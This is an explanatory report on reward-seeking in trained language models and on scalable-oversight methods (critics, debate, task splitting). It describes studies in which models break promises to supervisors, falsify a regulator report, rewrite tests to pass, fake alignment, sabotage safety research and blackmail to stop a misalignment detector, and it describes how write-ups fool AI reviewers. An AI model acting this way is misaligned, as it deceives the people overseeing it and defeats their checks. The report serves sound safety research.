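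Bowkis and colleagues propose to test transfer on finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. Researchers could train the model on various easier tasks and see which best prepares it to reach the known results. This would be closer to the real problem than a quiz with an answer key. A gap would remain between research that people have finished and research whose results they can't judge, and no experiment with known answers can close it.

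### Telling o3 what its grader wanted

Reward can't separate the two aims when the rater judges correctly, but an experimenter can by changing what a model believes about the rater. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using four snapshots from a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

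They changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and transcripts of meetings. Some of these described a harmless preference in programming style. In one version, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to code that builds a list in a single compact expression, while users preferred a step-by-step loop. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote programs, and nothing in the task mentioned style. The basic measurement was

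gap = share of compact code when the grader prefers it − share of compact code when users prefer it.

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The documents have to cover both the grader and the users, because a helpful model that read only about the grader might reasonably guess that users like the same style. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues converted the shares to odds and compared the logarithms, since a share already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

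They repeated this for three features of style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. They tested the resulting 36 altered copies of each snapshot on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor rose during training, whichever authority it was paired with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later snapshots absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened all the gaps. The rise was clear on short programming problems but mixed on two of the other sets.

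The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership insisted on finishing the task at any cost. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

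| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so 87% was close to its normal rate. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, noted that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

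This is the best direct evidence that a real training run can make a model more approval-seeking. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late snapshot was more honest than the early one. The late snapshot's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, which is what the objection predicts for systems that do well on checked tasks.

The honesty tests don't show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is grading, because both versions of the documents described a grader. The study also doesn't show that exact checks would have had the same effect. Højmark and colleagues don't report how often o3's graders were wrong, and if they were often wrong, training would have directly rewarded favoring the grader. The evidence comes from one training run of a model that is now old, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers tested the method on three models,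 each trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority correctly. But by its measure, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The study also suggests that faulty checks make a large difference. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding problems where they could pass by rewriting the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short problems, using the compact-code preference. Training that rewarded cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The invented documents never mentioned the tests that these models had learned to rewrite, so the models had learned something broader than a trick for passing tests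 and applied it to style choices unrelated to cheating.

Højmark and colleagues also tried telling models in their instructions what the grader wanted, but some models recognized the conflict between the grader and the users as a test. One model sided with the users because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. An approval-seeking system can therefore look outcome-seeking whenever it recognizes such a test.

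### When cheating on code spreads

A model that learns to cheat on checked tasks may pick up more than a habit of seeking approval. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to fake good behavior, reason about harmful goals and sabotage research on AI safety, none of which was part of the coding tasks. Rogero adds that RLHF then removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model by chatting with it would have thought the problem was gone.

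MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misconduct. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then measured misconduct in three tests. In the first, an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behavior in a wide range of conversations with each model. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned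 AI. In the third, it worked for a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse on these tests. Models that had cheated just as much, but with instructions saying that cheating was fine in this case, scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. When the researchers repaired the environment so that cheating no longer worked, training in it did not cause the misconduct. This result supports the claim that rewarding appearances is harmless on checkable tasks, since accurate checks left nothing harmful to carry over.

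The result for the inoculated models is harder to explain as a choice between two aims. They earned their reward by cheating on the same problems as the others, but behaved differently afterwards. Blackmail and framing a colleague don't please a grader either, so approval-seeking alone can't explain the misconduct of the models without the new instructions. A model probably learns something about what kind of system it is from the behavior that training reinforces. Cheating against the rules is then associated with other kinds of wrongdoing, while cheating with permission is a way of following instructions. If so, the meaning of a task can affect what carries over as much as the reward does.

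Developers might try to supply that meaning in advance instead of repeating it in every instruction. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weak spots in their tests. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat in training, it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents. Its four training runs had misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the first group only 1 time in 126, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

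Jose and Stastny had more success using other documents to connect cheating with particular ethical opinions. Models that later learned to cheat took on those opinions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. The model seemed to have absorbed the lesson in both cases, so asking it what it thought of cheating did not show developers how it would behave after further training.

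Inoculation prompting has mixed support too. Another group repeated the Anthropic experiment and found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Rogero notes that it leaves gaps, citing a study that found common remedies can hide the misconduct until something in the context triggers it. These experiments also used far more cheating than ordinary training contains. All 103 problems had faulty tests, whereas Anthropic found rewarded cheating of one kind in about 0.06% of episodes in its recent coding environments. Nobody has shown how much cheating it takes for the misconduct to spread, so a small number of bad checks may do little harm. To find out, a developer would have to look for the misconduct in the tasks where it might appear, including those nobody can check well.

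## Ways of making more work checkable

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if they could check more of the work. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge work they could not judge alone, usually with AI assistance. As AI systems improve, their work gets harder to judge, but they can also give the judge better help. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an early study of self-critique by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but were also better critics. The range of checkable work can keep up with AI progress only if the help improves as fast as the work gets harder to judge.

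### A critic that points to the flaw

An AI critic lists possible faults in a piece of work for a person to confirm. OpenAI gave an example in 2024 from CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. A program was supposed to accept only files in a folder called /safedir, so it checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass. For instance, the program would accept /safedir-private/passwords, which is in a different folder. A rater who had never thought of this could confirm it by testing the program with such a location.

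CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people who used it made fewer such mistakes than the model did alone. A second rater preferred their reviews to those of unaided people more than 60% of the time.

A review that people prefer isn't necessarily more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, using careful human verdicts as the answer key. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, people were more accurate.

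The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these sentences. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence. None of the other eight kinds of help significantly improved accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

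Even the four-point gain from the evidence was no longer measurable in a later round, when the raters had more experience. In that round, showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from showing people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% on 122 questions the model was unsure about. But the model alone scored 37.7%, and people improved significantly only on the questions it had answered correctly. Most of the gain came from people adopting its correct answers, so they caught few of its mistakes.

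Experts may not benefit either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

Critics are better at finding some faults than others. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. One of the papers had numbers in the wrong order, and an AI reviewer noticed that the resulting heart rate was physiologically impossible. Anybody can confirm such a mistake by looking at the number.

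Missing information is harder to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the seven missed errors by deleting something. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and published only those that gave the result they wanted, but no AI reviewer asked about it. Critics with this weakness would do little to discourage the silent omissions that Greenblatt described.

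People and AI reviewers seem to miss different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members at a large AI conference. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

### Two debaters and a judge

A rater who hears from only one AI system may be persuaded by it even when it is wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge has to recognize good objections but not come up with them.

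Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The debate works as follows:

1. The judge chooses an answer and states a confidence level. Somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose exploratory research, which is wrong.
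2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each receive one of the answers to defend. They write up to 100 words at the same time, without seeing each other's argument. The debater with the correct answer could mention Concorde, for instance.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for three turns in all. The other debater now has to explain Concorde away.
4. The judge reads the debate and chooses again.

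The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half the judges in each to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The largest gain came from combining the judges' verdicts in small groups and giving confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not raise accuracy further.

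Guessing would give 50%, so even with these improvements a single judge was still wrong much of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, a smaller gain from a higher starting point, while a single adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges became less accurate as the single adviser became stronger, because they agreed with it more often. Ordinary RLHF resembles the single adviser, since the rater usually gets information only from the system being trained to win approval. Not every form of debate helps, however, as Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing AI fact-checks and accuracy did not improve.

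Elasky and colleagues tested debate with AI judges instead of people. In each of five pairs of models, the weaker model judged the stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The improvement came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic had no effect in the other two pairs. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer might get most of the benefit from one critique.

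The benefit also has to last through training, when the system can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the reward rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%.

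At first, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. The judge favored length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

### Splitting the task

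A person who can't judge a whole task may be able to judge its parts. In the small-business accounts, an AI system could match each of the 1,200 payments to a receipt, show the two side by side and give each match a confidence rating. If 40 matches had low ratings, a person could check those in two hours instead of spending 60 hours on all of them. But the person would find the twelve false entries only if they were among the 40.

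Xu and colleagues tested a similar method. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts and answered them. When its confidence in an answer was below 80%, which happened about a fifth of the time, it passed that part to a person. It then combined all the answers. The table shows how many questions each approach got right out of the 122 on which the researchers compared all the methods. The people were not experts, and the figures for unaided people and for splitting are majority verdicts.

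| Kind of question | Questions | Unaided people | Splitting | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Searching for facts | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The largest gain was 25 percentage points, on long passages, but the model did equally well on those without human help. Splitting beat both the people and the model only on fact searches and exam questions, by two questions each. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

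The complete failure on deception came from how the model divided the task. It divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and none of them covered whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to notice. Different instructions might fix this, but a person who relies on an AI system to divide a task also relies on it to include the important question.

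For tasks that don't divide easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that experts supervise the same task, each from their own field. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease, and training can use that partial information.

### Arguments too long to search

In theory, debate could let people judge very long arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one model makes a series of claims and the other can stop at any claim it disputes. The judge rules on that claim alone, and whichever model is right about it wins. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can reach the right verdict by reading a very small part of a debate, even for complex problems.

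Debate works only if the honest debater knows which claim to dispute. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that has one wrong step, and neither debater can tell which step it is. The honest debater can say there is a mistake somewhere, but a step picked at random will be sound 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject an argument on the strength of that complaint, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

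In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The models repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

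In the example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. A prover that can't locate the mistake can't expect to gain by challenging these estimates, since they are accurate on average. But together they give the conclusion little support. If the steps were independent, the probability that all 100 were right would be about 37%.

The method's guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims do not change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument is not stable, because raising each probability from 99% to 99.99% would raise the conclusion's probability from 37% to 99%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that tolerates small errors, perhaps one with several separate lines of evidence. When such an argument exists, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, but some true conclusions may have no such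 argument.

It is also unclear how often the problem would arise in practice. Carro and colleagues ran debates of at most 600 words, so their results are weak evidence about arguments with hundreds of steps.

### Parts that experts still dispute

Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts of a divided task will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next AI system. Most methods assume that one person can answer each part correctly, but experts may disagree about that question.

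Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Even that may not be enough when a task has many parts. Suppose people judge a whole task correctly 60% of the time. If they divide it into ten parts and judge each correctly 90% of the time, they will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. If the overall verdict requires all ten judgments to be right, they need about 95% accuracy on each part to match the original 60%.

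Bowkis and colleagues also argue that no current method is good at combining evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason, as in their example of ten safety papers based on one theory. Debate usually treats a conclusion as following from a series of claims, which doesn't suit a safety assessment. They suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another system can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer connections to consider. But if the original research relied on a mistaken theory, the condensed version could pass this test by reproducing the same errors.

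### Misleading write-ups

The way work is presented can also mislead an AI reviewer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. Greenblatt saw write-ups convince AI reviewers that a model had done work it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer which kind of cheating to look for.

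Reviewers can check the evidence behind a report's most important statements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends confirming that the changed code behaves as described and running the test that the report names.

### Better than before

Defenders of these methods can reply that a check is useful if it is better than the one it replaces, even if it is imperfect. For example, debate can be worth using even if it leaves some questions unsettled, when the alternative is a rater who hears from only one persuasive adviser. Raters can also decline to judge work that remains unclear, and developers can leave that work out of training.

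Across Carro and colleagues' debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of the verdicts reached after a debate were correct. When judges reported at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were correct, but only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident. Out of 100 verdicts, a developer who kept only the confident ones would have about 21 correct and 7 wrong, instead of 61 correct and 39 wrong. This would remove most of the wrong verdicts but also two-thirds of the correct ones. If the 7 remaining wrong verdicts all had the same kind of mistake, training could still make that mistake more common.

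An oversight method can also improve and still fall behind the systems it checks. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful about using debate in training, because the critic is the same model as the system it criticizes and so improves along with it. In their experiment, a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

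### What the help costs

Whether a method is worth using depends on the cost of the mistakes it prevents. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious error, and a critic raises the share of these errors that raters catch from 20% to 60%. In 100 reports, raters would catch four more errors. If checking the critic's comments takes 15 minutes per report and a rater costs $60 an hour, the checking costs $1,500, or $375 for each additional error caught. That would be worth paying to avoid a $5,000 tax penalty, but not to correct a misspelled name.

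The next table gives rough estimates of the time people would spend on the experiments. The estimates assume that a person takes three minutes to check a critic's comment and reads 200 words a minute.

| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic reviewing a psychology paper (Litvak) | $0.30 for the model and about 2.6 hours to check 51 comments | Caught about 7 of 10 planted errors |
| Quoted evidence for fact-checkers (Jain and colleagues) | About 120 hours of rating | About 70 more correct verdicts on 1,918 sentences than the AI alone |
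| Debate before one judge (Carro and colleagues) | About 3 minutes of reading per question | About 16 more correct verdicts per 100 questions |
| Splitting (Xu and colleagues) | Human answers to about two parts per question | 7 fewer correct answers on 122 questions than unaided people |

For the critic, the model's fee matters little compared with the time people spend checking its comments. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were mistaken, and if many were, much of that time would be wasted. Still, a few hours is little compared with the time it takes to write a research paper. The fact-checkers needed nearly two hours for each additional correct verdict, which is too long for ordinary chatbot replies but might be worthwhile for medical advice that thousands of people will read. Debate took the least time per question, though a verdict that is right 58% of the time isn't very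 useful unless several judges vote. Splitting looks worth developing for fact searches, but it made deception harder to detect.

These comparisons are only a rough guide because the tasks and starting points differ so much. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against other kinds of scalable oversight for AI agents in commercial use. The highest-stakes work is probably assessing the safety of a powerful new system. More spending would help there only if it also produced a better way to combine the evidence.
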